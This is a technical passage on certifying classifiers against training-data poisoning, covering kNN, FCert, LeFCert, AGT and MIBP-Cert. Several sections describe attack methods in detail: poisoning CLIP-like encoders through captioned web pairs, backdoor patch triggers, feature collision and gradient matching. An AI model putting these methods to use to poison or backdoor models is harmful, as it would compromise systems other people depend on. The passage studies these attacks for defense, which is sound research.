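| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| Cora (scientific papers) | 74% | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| CiteSeer (scientific papers) | 59% | 49% | 9% | 0% |

However good the features are, no label can get more than ten votes here, so an attacker who changes five of them can force at least a tie. The image results are also rough, since each percentage comes from only 50 test images. Lai and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter labeled examples arbitrarily but can't alter the encoder. They use kNN mainly as a baseline for a method that compares distances instead of counting votes.

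### When the encoder learns from the poison

If the encoder trains on the suspect data, a poisoned example can change the features of every other example, and therefore the order of the neighbors. This can invalidate the certificate even with a toy encoder.

Suppose each training example has a width and a height, and the encoder keeps whichever of the two varies more across the training set. Seven A's have width 0 and height 1, and seven B's have width 3 and height 0. Width varies more, so the encoder keeps width. For an input with width 0 and height 0, the seven nearest examples are the A's. With k = 7 the vote is 7–0, and the formula gives a certificate of 3.

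An attacker adds one example with width 0 and height 100. Height now varies more than width, so the encoder keeps height. The seven B's match the input's height exactly, and the vote becomes 0–7. This one insertion replaces all seven neighbors, even though the inserted example is too far from the input to vote.

Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce the number of features, can fail similarly because it follows the directions in which the data varies most. In a deep encoder, one example among many thousands usually has a much smaller effect, but the vote-margin proof does not bound that effect. Fine-tuning a clean encoder on the suspect data creates the same problem because the encoder is no longer fixed.

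### Encoders trained on poisoned web data

A user can avoid that problem by downloading an encoder and using it without changing its weights. But someone may have poisoned the data its developers trained it on. CLIP and similar encoders learn from pairs of images and captions collected from the web, and nobody checks all the pairs. Their contrastive training pulls the features of each image toward those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of other captions.

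Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained contrastive models on poisoned data. To make a model confuse a particular photograph with a basketball, they added copies of the photograph with captions that mention basketball. The attack fails if training matches the image and caption by moving the caption's features instead of the image's. They used many different captions so that moving the features of one image would be simpler than moving those of every caption.

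Three poisoned pairs among 3 million gave the photograph the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Both figures are for zero-shot classification, which compares an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a basketball".

A backdoor attack needed more poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis put a small checkered patch on 300 images, or 0.01% of the data, and the attack succeeded about half the time. The patch also changed which images the model treated as similar. Two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as a change in the geometry of the features as well as in the boundaries between labels. This is a particular concern for kNN, which relies entirely on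 that geometry.

Suppose a backdoored encoder maps any photograph with the patch close to trucks in feature space. A user has a clean set of labeled photographs and uses it to classify a photograph of a ship with the patch. Of its 5,000 nearest neighbors, 4,000 vote "truck" and 500 vote "automobile", so the certificate is at least 1,749. The certificate is valid because 1,749 changes to the labeled photographs could not alter the prediction. But the attacker still controls the prediction through the encoder, even though the labeled photographs are all clean.

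The theorem therefore requires a fixed encoder, and protection against the attacker also requires that the encoder be unpoisoned. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has poisoned CLIP. Carlini and Terzis didn't test kNN, and some of their backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification seemed to fail when they trained a linear classifier on the features. It is therefore unclear how often a poisoned encoder would mislead kNN.

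Recent work still treats the threat as unsolved. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a pretraining-stage defense against an attacker who can only add image–caption pairs. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also considers an attacker who controls the training and releases the poisoned encoder on a public platform. Anyone who downloads it may inherit the backdoor, even if their own data is clean.

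### Keeping the guarantee, and what it costs

With hand-designed features, such as edge histograms, the robustness argument does not depend on an encoder. The 43.0% gain from CLIP shows how much certified accuracy a classifier can lose on photographs by using hand-designed features instead.

Another option is to train an encoder on a smaller collection that the user trusts. *SAGE* trains its encoder on CIFAR-100 and applies it to CIFAR-10 without further training, so poisoning CIFAR-10 cannot change the encoder. If CIFAR-100 is clean, kNN on those features keeps the full vote-margin certificate. However, the features fit the task less well. *SAGE* warns that an encoder trained on everyday photographs may do worse on medical images, and a hospital might struggle to find a large trusted collection of its own.

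A user who has only suspect data can split it into parts, train a separate encoder on each part, and run a kNN classifier on each part's features. A vote among the classifiers determines the label. If each example's contents alone determine its part, inserting or deleting one example affects only one part. Replacing an example can affect two, because the new contents may belong in a different part from the old.

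Suppose 50,000 images are split into 50 parts, and "ship" beats "truck" by 40 votes to 6 but would lose a tie. The 34-vote margin guarantees the prediction against up to 16 corrupted parts, which means 16 insertions or 8 replacements. Each encoder learns from just 1,000 images. More parts allow a larger margin but leave each encoder with less data. When Jia and colleagues compared kNN with voting networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, they used 500 parts of 100 images each.

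The remaining option is to train one encoder on all the suspect data and prove a bound on how far poison could have moved its weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes such bounds for training by gradient descent. In one experiment, it fine-tuned a pre-trained classifier to detect drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, in medical scans. Changes of slightly more than 0.02 to about 500 images per batch of 6,000 pushed the certified accuracy below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

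At that point, the guaranteed performance is worse than what the user would get without fine-tuning. Certifying kNN would also require converting the bounds on the weights into bounds on every distance, which would loosen them further. Leaving the encoder fixed and adding labeled examples avoids both problems.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

Nearest neighbors in feature space can also help clean a training set before a network is trained on it. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compare each training example's label with the most common label among its k nearest neighbors, and discard the example if the two differ. Their method, Deep k-NN, comes with no certificate of robustness.

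They designed it against clean-label attacks that work by feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label one particular airplane "frog". The attacker slightly alters photographs of frogs so that their features nearly match the airplane's. The photographs still look like frogs to a person, so the label "frog" is still correct. When the network learns to label them "frog", its decision boundary shifts to include the airplane too. A related attack, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the airplane in feature space with poisoned frogs instead of placing them all close to it.

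In both cases, the poisoned frogs lie among airplanes in feature space, so their neighbors outvote them. Peri and colleagues expect the filter to work whenever k is more than twice the number of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, it removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex-polytope poisons, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images, respectively. None of the attacks succeeded after filtering.

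Peri and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on where the poisoned images lie in feature space. If k is too small and the poisoned frogs are tightly clustered, each one's nearest neighbors may be mostly other poisoned frogs with the same label. If the airplane belongs to a class with few examples, there may not be enough airplanes nearby to outvote the poisoned frogs. In their tests, they fixed this by copying images from the small classes until all classes were the same size.

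Beta Poisoning mixes several genuine examples of one class and gives the result another label. The poisoned examples tend to cluster near the center of the original class, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) uses this clustering to detect them. One of its filters flags an example if its average distance to its neighbors is suspiciously small. Another checks whether the majority label among the neighbors changes when the neighborhood doubles in size, as it does at the edge of a cluster.

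The filter based on average distance made no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but Gulciftci and Gursoy built it for this one attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could try spreading the poison out. A perfect score against a known attack is much weaker evidence than a certificate, which covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Deep k-NN in the SAGE comparison

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Besides feature collision, it used Bullseye Polytope, which places the target near the middle of the surrounding poison, and gradient matching. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them changes the network's weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. It doesn't try to move the poison near the target. *SAGE* ran 20 trials per setting. The second column gives the largest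 permitted change to a pixel value, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Largest change | Poisons removed by Deep k-NN | Poisons removed by SAGE | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 490 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85 | 497 | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 496 | 35% | 10% |
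| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 65 | 500 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 176 | 496 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 219 | 500 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 19 | 482 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 39 | 480 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 56 | 496 | 100% | 5% |

Deep k-NN missed more than half of the poison in every setting and 96% of it in the worst. The likely reason is that most of the poisoned frogs were still among other frogs in feature space, where their correct labels matched those of their neighbors. The filter caught more poison as the permitted change grew, which fits this explanation. It caught the least with gradient matching. A small k can't explain the misses, because *SAGE* set k to 5,000, five times what Peri and colleagues' rule requires.

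Peri and colleagues ran an easier test. They counted only poison sets that fooled an undefended network, and they blended a faint copy of the target into their feature-collision images. In *SAGE*, feature collision failed in most trials even without a defense, so much of the poison there had probably never come close to its target in feature space.

The attacks usually failed after filtering, even though most of the poison remained. The filter may have removed the examples nearest the target, which probably contribute most to the attack. For gradient matching, the defended networks probably also differed from the undefended ones in some other aspect of training, which may also have weakened the attack. Test accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after Deep k-NN, and the removal of fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images could hardly explain that drop.

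SAGE's own filter did much better because it had more information. It assumes that an expert has already verified 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. It compares every other image with these 22 and removes the image if the weighted vote for "poisoned" reaches one half. The filter cut attack success to 5% or less in all nine settings, but four backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. The paper offers no general guarantee and does not test an attacker who makes the poisoned images less alike so that the two verified ones resemble few of the others.

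### Filters and certificates together

Running Deep k-NN before kNN would invalidate the vote-margin certificate, because one poisoned example can make the filter discard several clean ones. In the earlier example of five A's around a stray B, inserting a second B would make Deep k-NN with k = 3 discard all five A's. If those A's were voting on an input, that single insertion would remove five votes from the winning label.

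The rule in *SAGE* doesn't have this problem as long as the encoder and the verified images stay the same. It keeps or removes each image based only on a comparison with the verified ones, so adding or altering one image never affects whether another is kept. Changing e examples before filtering therefore changes at most e examples afterward, and the certificate computed on the filtered set remains valid.

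In the *SAGE* experiments, the attacker replaced 500 training images, the same number at which Jia and colleagues reported the gain from CLIP. If kNN on features from a clean, fixed encoder has a certificate of 500 for an input, none of these attacks could change the predicted label, even if a filter missed every poisoned image. The certificate does not cover a network trained on the same images.

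## Certifying distances instead of votes when examples are few

A pre-trained encoder lets people build a classifier from very few labeled examples, which researchers call few-shot classification. For example, someone who wants to tell five bird species apart might download five photographs of each and compare their features with those of a new photograph. A C-way-K-shot task has C classes with K labeled examples each.

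With so few examples, a single poisoned one can have a large effect. ProtoNet, a common few-shot method, averages the features of each class's examples and predicts the class whose average is closest to the input. An attacker who moves one example far enough can move that average anywhere. kNN is harder to manipulate, but it has few votes to count. With k = 5, the vote-margin certificate is at most 2, and it is 0 for a 3–1–1 vote if the winning label loses ties.

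A vote also discards how close an example was, since it records only that the example was among the k nearest. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses the distances instead.

### Trimming the distances

FCert treats each class separately. It measures the distance from the input to each of the K examples in feature space and sorts the results, so that d_1 ≤ d_2 ≤ … ≤ d_K. It then drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest distances and averages the rest:

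R = (sum of d_i for i from K′ + 1 to K − K′) / (K − 2K′).

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest R. At least one distance must remain after trimming, so K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down. With K = 5 and K′ = 2, only the middle distance is left.

Now suppose an attacker changes T of the examples in one class, with T no larger than K′. After the change, the i-th smallest distance can't exceed d_(i+T). The class originally had i + T distances up to that value, and the attacker changed at most T of them, so at least i are still there. Counting from the other end shows that the new i-th smallest distance can't fall below d_(i−T). The average therefore stays between two limits:

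- at most (sum of d_i for i from K′ + 1 + T to K − K′ + T) / (K − 2K′)
- at least (sum of d_i for i from K′ + 1 − T to K − K′ − T) / (K − 2K′)

Wang and colleagues illustrate the upper limit with distances 1 to 5, K′ = 1 and T = 1. Before the attack, trimming leaves 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. The attacker can raise this average most by moving the nearest example beyond all the others. Trimming then leaves 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. Moving the example even farther has no effect, because FCert drops it anyway. If T is larger than K′, at least one poisoned distance can remain after trimming, and the average can grow as large as the distance measure allows.

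The prediction is safe if the upper limit for the predicted class is below the lower limit for every rival. As T grows, the upper limit never falls and the lower limits never rise, so a binary search between 0 and K′ finds the largest safe T. The table shows the limits for K = 5 and K′ = 2, with distances 1 to 5 for the predicted class and 6 to 10 for its only rival.

| Poisoned examples in each class | Predicted class, at most | Rival, at least |
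|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |

FCert therefore tolerates two poisoned examples in each class. Three would be enough to change the label, since an attacker could replace three of the rival class's examples with copies of the input and bring that class's middle distance down to 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight: some attack can change the label or force a tie with one more poisoned example than the certified number. When the certified number is below K′, the attack doesn't need new images. The attacker can raise the predicted class's average by overwriting some of its middle examples with copies of its farthest one, and lower a rival's average by overwriting some of the rival's middle examples with copies of its nearest one. When the certified number equals K′, the proof relies on distances that can grow without limit.

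### Poison in total or in each class

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of attack. A group attack can change T examples in total, while an individual attack can change T examples in every class. With five classes of five examples each, an individual attack with T = 2 can alter 10 of the 25 examples.

To certify against an individual attack, FCert compares the limits for the same T in every class, as in the table. A group attacker has to divide T changes among the classes. Only changes to the predicted class and one rival can help the attack, so FCert checks every split of T between the predicted class and each rival in turn. In the example with T = 2, the predicted class still wins, with distance limits of 5 against 8 if both changes go into its own examples, 4 against 7 if they are split, and 3 against 6 if both go into the rival's. The certificate is 2 for both kinds of attack, but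 for an individual attack it covers two changes in each class, four in total.

Both definitions require every class to keep exactly K examples. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because the user decides how many to collect. The requirement makes the attacker weaker than the one Jia and colleagues allow, who can relabel examples freely. Under FCert's rules, relabeling one example would leave one class one short and give another one extra, so the attacker would have to change a second example to restore K in each class.

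### Where distances do better than votes

In the example above, kNN with k = 5 also certifies two changes in total, because the five nearest examples all belong to the predicted class, which wins the vote 5–0. With two classes, K = 5, and K′ = 2, FCert is the same classifier as kNN with k = 5, because the class whose third-nearest example is closer also has the majority among the five nearest.

The two methods can differ when there are three or more classes. Suppose the distances from a photograph of a cat to the labeled examples are as follows.

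| Class | Distances |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Dog | 4, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Fox | 5, 13, 14, 15, 16 |

If the five nearest neighbors are three cats, a dog and a fox, and "cat" loses ties, the vote-margin certificate is 0. Even an attacker who must keep the class sizes fixed can change the prediction with two replacements, swapping the nearest cat for a very distant one and a distant dog for a copy of the input labeled "dog". The vote is then 2–2–1, and "dog" wins the tie.

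FCert with K′ = 2 certifies two changes in total, because "cat" keeps the smallest average however the attacker divides them.

| Where the two changes go | Cat, at most | Dog, at least | Fox, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in "cat" | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| One in "cat", one in a rival | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Both in a rival | 3 | 4 | 5 |

kNN does worse because the cats at distances 6 and 7 don't get to vote, even though they are closer than all but one of the dogs and all but one of the foxes. FCert takes all five cats into account and trims the stray dog and fox. Choosing a different k doesn't close the gap, since no value gives a vote-margin certificate above 1 here.

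Individual attacks are especially damaging to kNN when there are many classes. Suppose the predicted class has all five votes in a five-way task, and the attacker puts one copy of the input into each of the four other classes. The copies take four of the votes, so all five classes are tied at one each. FCert compares the predicted class with one rival at a time, so only one of the four copies affects each comparison.

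### Birds, everyday photographs and newsgroup posts

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on CUB200-2011 (bird photographs), CIFAR-FS (small everyday photographs), and *tiered*ImageNet. They used CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions. For each setting, they drew 20 random sets of labeled examples and tested one image per class with each set, so the five-way-five-shot results are based on 100 test images and those for the largest setting, 15-way-15-shot, on 300.

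Wang and colleagues compared FCert with three other certified methods: kNN with k = K, bagging, and a partition ensemble, which divides the examples among K classifiers that then vote. They report that, without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot methods, and that it had higher certified accuracy than all three certified methods under both kinds of attack. They report the same for text, using newsgroup posts and encoders from Google and OpenAI.

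The ensembles are at a disadvantage in the five-way-five-shot task because each of their classifiers gets only about five examples, one per class on average. If the examples are assigned at random, a classifier has no example of the correct class about a third of the time and so can't vote for it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem on common graph datasets, where partition ensembles fail partly because so few nodes have labels.

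Wang and colleagues also compared FCert with two methods that have no certificate, ProtoNet and a linear classifier. Under a feature collision attack, both were less accurate than FCert is guaranteed to be under any attack of the same size.

The amount of trimming matters more than the choice of distance measure. A larger K′ raised certified accuracy and barely affected accuracy without an attack. In one test on birds, with 15 classes, 15 examples per class and K′ = 5, accuracy under an actual attack was 97.4% with two poisoned examples in each class and 94.0% with four. It fell to 53.6% with six, one more than FCert trims from each end, and to zero with eight, when most of each class was poisoned.

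FCert requires almost no extra computation. On the bird photographs with CLIP, it took about 8 milliseconds to prepare the classifier and label one image, compared with 9 for kNN and almost 300 for bagging.

### Adding the names of the classes

CLIP can also turn the names of the classes into features. FCert doesn't use this, and Lai and colleagues added it in a method called LeFCert. Its score for a class, where lower is better, is

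P + λ · Q · t.

P is the sum of the distances from the input to the class's examples after trimming. Q is the trimmed average distance from those examples to the class name, t is the distance from the input to the class name, and λ sets how much the names count. Poisoned examples can change P and Q but not t. Trimming limits P and Q in the same way as in FCert, so the proof carries over. (The theorem is printed with the distances in descending order, but its formulas are correct only for ascending order.)

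Lai and colleagues wanted the name to count for more when the labeled examples agree with it. Their original formula, which uses similarities, does this. But when they replace similarities with distances, the weight Q on the name grows as the examples move away from it. This is the opposite of what they intended, though the certificate is valid either way.

The table compares the methods on five-way, ten-shot tasks, including some on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer. The first figure in each cell is accuracy without poisoning, and the second is certified accuracy when an attacker can change three examples in total.

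| Dataset | kNN | Partition ensemble | FCert | LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 80% / 48% | 88% / 60% | 88% / 72% | 98% / 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 82% / 56% | 88% / 66% | 92% / 70% | 98% / 92% |
| CUB200-2011 | 86% / 46% | 94% / 66% | 96% / 66% | 96% / 84% |
| Cora | 74% / 20% | 75% / 26% | 71% / 31% | 79% / 45% |
| CiteSeer | 59% / 9% | 65% / 16% | 53% / 19% | 65% / 49% |

FCert certifies more than kNN on every dataset, but its lead over the partition ensemble is less clear than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. The two are level on the bird photographs, and with one poisoned example the ensemble is ahead by 92% to 88%, a difference of only two of the 50 test images. Without poisoning, FCert is also the least accurate of the four methods on the citation networks.

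The large gain from LeFCert probably comes mostly from the class names, which no poisoned photograph can change. An even simpler method would be zero-shot classification, which uses the names alone. Poisoned labeled examples can't affect it, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Lai and colleagues describe its accuracy as limited but don't include it among their baselines. The comparison would be useful because none of the four methods in the table certifies anything once an attacker can change five of the ten examples in a class.

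### One budget for many test inputs

The figures so far assume that the attacker can poison the examples differently for each test input. Lai and colleagues also certify test inputs jointly, since an attacker who uses the whole budget on one class cannot poison any other. With five classes and a budget of four, there are only 126 ways to choose how many examples to poison in each class. Their method checks each one, counts how many predictions it could change, and takes the worst case. The count is still pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can choose different examples within a class for each test input.

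On Tiered-ImageNet with four poisoned examples, this raised certified accuracy from 71% to 85%. On CiteSeer, certified accuracy rose from 15% to 31%, compared with 7% for FCert. The calculation took about 6 seconds on each image dataset, while separate certificates took less than 3.

### Small changes to most of the examples

None of these certificates helps when the attacker has altered most of a class, even if each alteration is faint. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, had already extended randomized smoothing to few-shot classifiers, with a certificate against small perturbations. Lai and colleagues apply the idea to poisoned examples. They add noise to an image many times and average the resulting features. If the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the image by a length r can move the averaged features by at most

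r · √(2 / (πσ²)).

With r = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is 0.08. Each poisoned example can then shift its distance from the input only slightly, so the prediction may be safe even if every example in the class is poisoned.

On Tiered-ImageNet, this version certified 8% of test images against seven poisoned examples. A variant that removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, certified 48%. The noise has drawbacks, though. With three poisoned examples, the variant certified 74%, while plain LeFCert certified 92% even with no limit on the size of the changes. The variant also took about an hour for 50 test images, compared with 5 seconds for plain LeFCert, and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

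The certificate also covers only tiny changes. The smallest change in the *SAGE* tests alters every pixel by 8 levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. On a 224 × 224 color image, that change has a length of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than 100 times what the certificate covers.

### Who would poison 25 photographs?

The reviewers who accepted *FCert* for a 2024 security conference doubted that poisoning is a realistic threat in many few-shot settings. A user who needs only 25 photographs can often take them personally or get them from a trusted source, but can rarely do so with 50,000. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no opportunity to poison the data in such cases.

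They answer that many users will download the examples and that looking at them isn't enough. In one demonstration, a single altered image made a linear classifier label a dog "cat", even though the image looked the same as the original and had the correct label. They also expect trimming to help with examples that are merely unusual, since their distances tend to be extreme too.

FCert also assumes a clean encoder, and Wang and colleagues leave certification with a compromised one to future work.

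## Why a single trained network has no comparable guarantee

The certificates for kNN and FCert both rely on stored examples being separate from one another. A network trained by gradient descent has no such separation, because every training example helps set all its weights.

### How one example reaches every weight

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of training examples and computes each example's gradient, the set of rates at which the error would grow if each weight increased. It then averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights.

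A network with two weights is enough to show how poison spreads. It multiplies the input x by u and then by v, so it predicts uvx, and its error is half the squared difference from the target. The two clean training examples are an input of 1 with target 1 and an input of 2 with target 2. With u = v = 1, the network fits both perfectly, so their gradients are zero and further training on them would not change the weights.

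An attacker now adds an input of 1 with target −1. Its gradient is 2 for each weight, and the two clean examples have zero gradient, so the average over the three examples is 2/3. With a step size of 0.15, both weights fall from 1 to 0.9. The network then predicts 0.81 and 1.62 for the two clean inputs, so it no longer fits either. Their gradients are now about −0.17 and −0.68 for each weight, which will partly offset the poisoned example's gradient at the next step. Even for an input of 10, which is far from every training example, the prediction drops from 10 to 8.1.

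One insertion has changed both weights, the gradients of both clean examples, and the prediction for every input except 0. In a large network, the same happens to millions of weights over thousands of steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous step changed.

In kNN with a fixed k, only the k + n nearest examples can affect an input's label after n removals. For k = 5,000 and n = 180, that is 5,180 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, each with one vote. For a network, ruling out the influence of the other training examples requires analyzing the training process.

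### Linear classifiers as a middle case

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. Like a network, it fits one set of weights to all the training examples, but it has only one layer. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* counts the label flips an attacker needs before some linear classifier fits every poisoned label and gives the target input the attacker's label. For one handwritten 0, flipping two labels out of thousands was enough that such a classifier could label it a 4.

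An exact calculation needs a yes-or-no variable for each training example, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of examples. The paper therefore splits the training set into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the flips. The total is a valid lower bound because a classifier must disagree with at least the minimum number of original labels in each part. The bound can be too low because different parts may reach their minimum with different classifiers. On 15 public datasets, the average number of flips needed was as low as 3%, presumably of the training labels.

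These bounds cover any training procedure that fits all the labels it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim uses. This generality also means that making the required number of label flips doesn't guarantee success, since the victim's procedure may produce a different classifier that also fits the labels.

### Why sound bounds grow loose

A sound method has to account for every set of weights that poisoning could produce. Together, these possibilities usually form a region too complicated to store exactly, so most methods store a simpler region that contains it, such as one defined by a lowest and highest value for each weight.

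An illustration with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the clean data pulls it toward a value w*. The clean gradient is h(w − w*) with h = 1, and the step size is 0.1. The poisoned share of the data adds an unknown amount u to each step, somewhere in a range of width 0.02. Each step is then

w_new = w − 0.1 · (w − w*) + u.

Let s be the gap between the highest and lowest weights that an attacker could have reached so far. At each step, the clean data pulls the higher weight down by more than the lower one, which shrinks the gap by a tenth, and the new poison then widens it by 0.02. The new gap is 0.9s + 0.02, which converges to 0.2 over repeated steps.

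Plain interval arithmetic treats the old weight and the gradient as two separate ranges. To find the highest new weight, it takes the highest old weight and subtracts the lowest gradient, but no training run has both, because the lowest gradient belongs to the lowest old weight. Each update therefore turns a computed spread of s into 1.1s + 0.02, so the spread grows without limit as training continues.

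| Steps | True spread | Spread from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2,756 |

After 50 steps, the interval is more than 100 times too wide. It is still sound, because it contains every weight the attacker could reach, but to be certified, a prediction would also have to hold for a huge range of weights the attacker could not reach.

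Sometimes, though, the interval grows because the true spread does. If h were −1, the clean data would push the weight away from w*, and the true spread would also grow as 1.1s + 0.02, so the interval would be exact. A real network's error can curve either way as its weights change, so a small amount of poison may actually lead training to quite different weights.

### Bounding the weights step by step

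*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT) computes such ranges for real training runs. At every step, it passes the ranges of the weights through the network to get a range for each example's gradient. It then assumes, for each weight separately, that the attacker chose the n examples in the batch that would move that weight the most. A real attacker has to choose the same n examples for all the weights, so the ranges are wider than necessary. After training, AGT certifies a prediction if its label has the highest score for every combination of weights within the ranges.

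An arbitrary replacement example could have a gradient of any size and move the weights without limit. To prevent this, AGT clips every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ during training. The n inserted examples then contribute at most nκ to the sum over a batch. The certificate applies only to networks trained with the same clipping.

The proof also assumes that the initial weights, the order of the training examples and settings such as the step size are fixed. It therefore applies to only one training run, with each poisoned example replacing an original one, and has to be redone for a new random start.

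The paper measures how loose the ranges are on a model with 10 weights, trained on 128 points from two interleaved half-moons, when an attacker can flip one label. It compares intervals with an exact optimization program that handles one or more training steps at a time. Total width is the sum of the widths of the ranges for all 10 weights.

| Method | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
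| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact program, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining the model with each possible flip showed that the ranges in the last row are as tight as possible, since some flip reaches each end of every weight's range. After only 14 training steps, about 95% of the interval width therefore lay outside the range that flips could reach. Solving each step exactly didn't fix this, because between steps the program still replaced the set of reachable weights with a separate range for each weight.

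Intervals scale to larger problems if the attacker is weak enough. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts household electricity use, AGT gave informative limits on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. The paper also reports that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes over the data, which restricts how people can train the network.

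Classification into many labels is harder. On MNIST with flipped labels, AGT reduced each image to 32 features before training, a step the attacker can't affect because the attack changes only labels. Its guarantees were stronger than a noise-based method's when there were few flips, but weaker than those of a voting ensemble of 3,000 networks at every number of flips tested. AGT took seconds, while the ensemble took about 20 hours.

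In the eye-scan experiment, where AGT fine-tuned only the last layer, it tolerated wrong labels better than altered images. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original classifier only when about 600 scans in each batch of 6,000 were mislabeled. The guarantee was much weaker against a backdoor attacker, who could also alter the test scan. Changes of 0.009 to the test scan were enough to push the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no poison in the training data.

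### Keeping track of dependencies

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) also replaces intervals with an exact program for each training step. Besides the weight update, the program tracks dependencies inside the network. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 2. One hidden neuron computes x_1 + x_2, and the other computes max(x_1 − x_2, 0). The output is the second neuron minus the first.

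The neurons range from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But an output of 2 would require x_1 + x_2 = 0 and x_1 − x_2 = 2, which is impossible for inputs in this range. The exact program gives an upper bound of 0. In training, this tighter bound also leads to tighter gradients.

Lorenz and colleagues tested their method, MIBP-Cert, against an attacker who can alter every training example, but only by a small amount ε. On a half-moons dataset with ε = 0.0001, it did no better than an earlier version of AGT or their own interval method, FullCert. All three had a certified accuracy of about 83–84%. With ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert kept 81.4%, while the other two dropped to 69.0% and 71.5%. On breast cancer data with the same ε, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

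The method can also be used when data is uncertain but nobody has attacked it. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues let every missing answer take any valid value and proved that 95.8% of the predictions would stay the same. This does not mean the predictions were good, since the classifier was right only 56.3% of the time.

MIBP-Cert solves two optimization problems for each weight at each step, one for the weight's lowest value and one for its highest, so a network with 10 million weights would need 20 million per step. Lorenz and colleagues avoid the runaway growth of intervals, but their argument for stable training assumes that the error is convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere, as in the case h = 1 above. The error of a deep network is not generally convex.

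### Solving the whole attack exactly

Sosnin and colleagues put the attacker's choices, all the training steps and the final test into one mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to alter a particular example, with continuous values. Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, and any limit it proves on the attacker's success is a valid certificate. When the best attack found reaches the proven limit, the answer is exact, so the method is both sound and complete for that training run.

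To speed up the search for attacks, a separate program swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrains the model and reports any improvement to the solver. For up to about four label flips, this program can try every combination and prove by itself that it has found the best attack.

The experiments used only single linear layers, with 80 to 320 training examples. On Halfmoons, with 100 training points and an hour per problem, the solver proved its attacks optimal only for fewer than six label flips. Even this required more than trying every combination, since there are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels. For six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid guarantee but couldn't establish whether a stronger attack existed than the one it had found.

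Earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of test inputs in all of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, and each example does make up a larger share of its batch when there are few examples.

Exact solutions also show what the worst attack looks like. In one task, predicting how a patient's diabetes will progress, the attacker wanted to keep the training error as high as possible. The worst attack changed 50 of the 320 target values by up to 0.5 each, and the training error then oscillated instead of settling.

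### Infinitely wide networks

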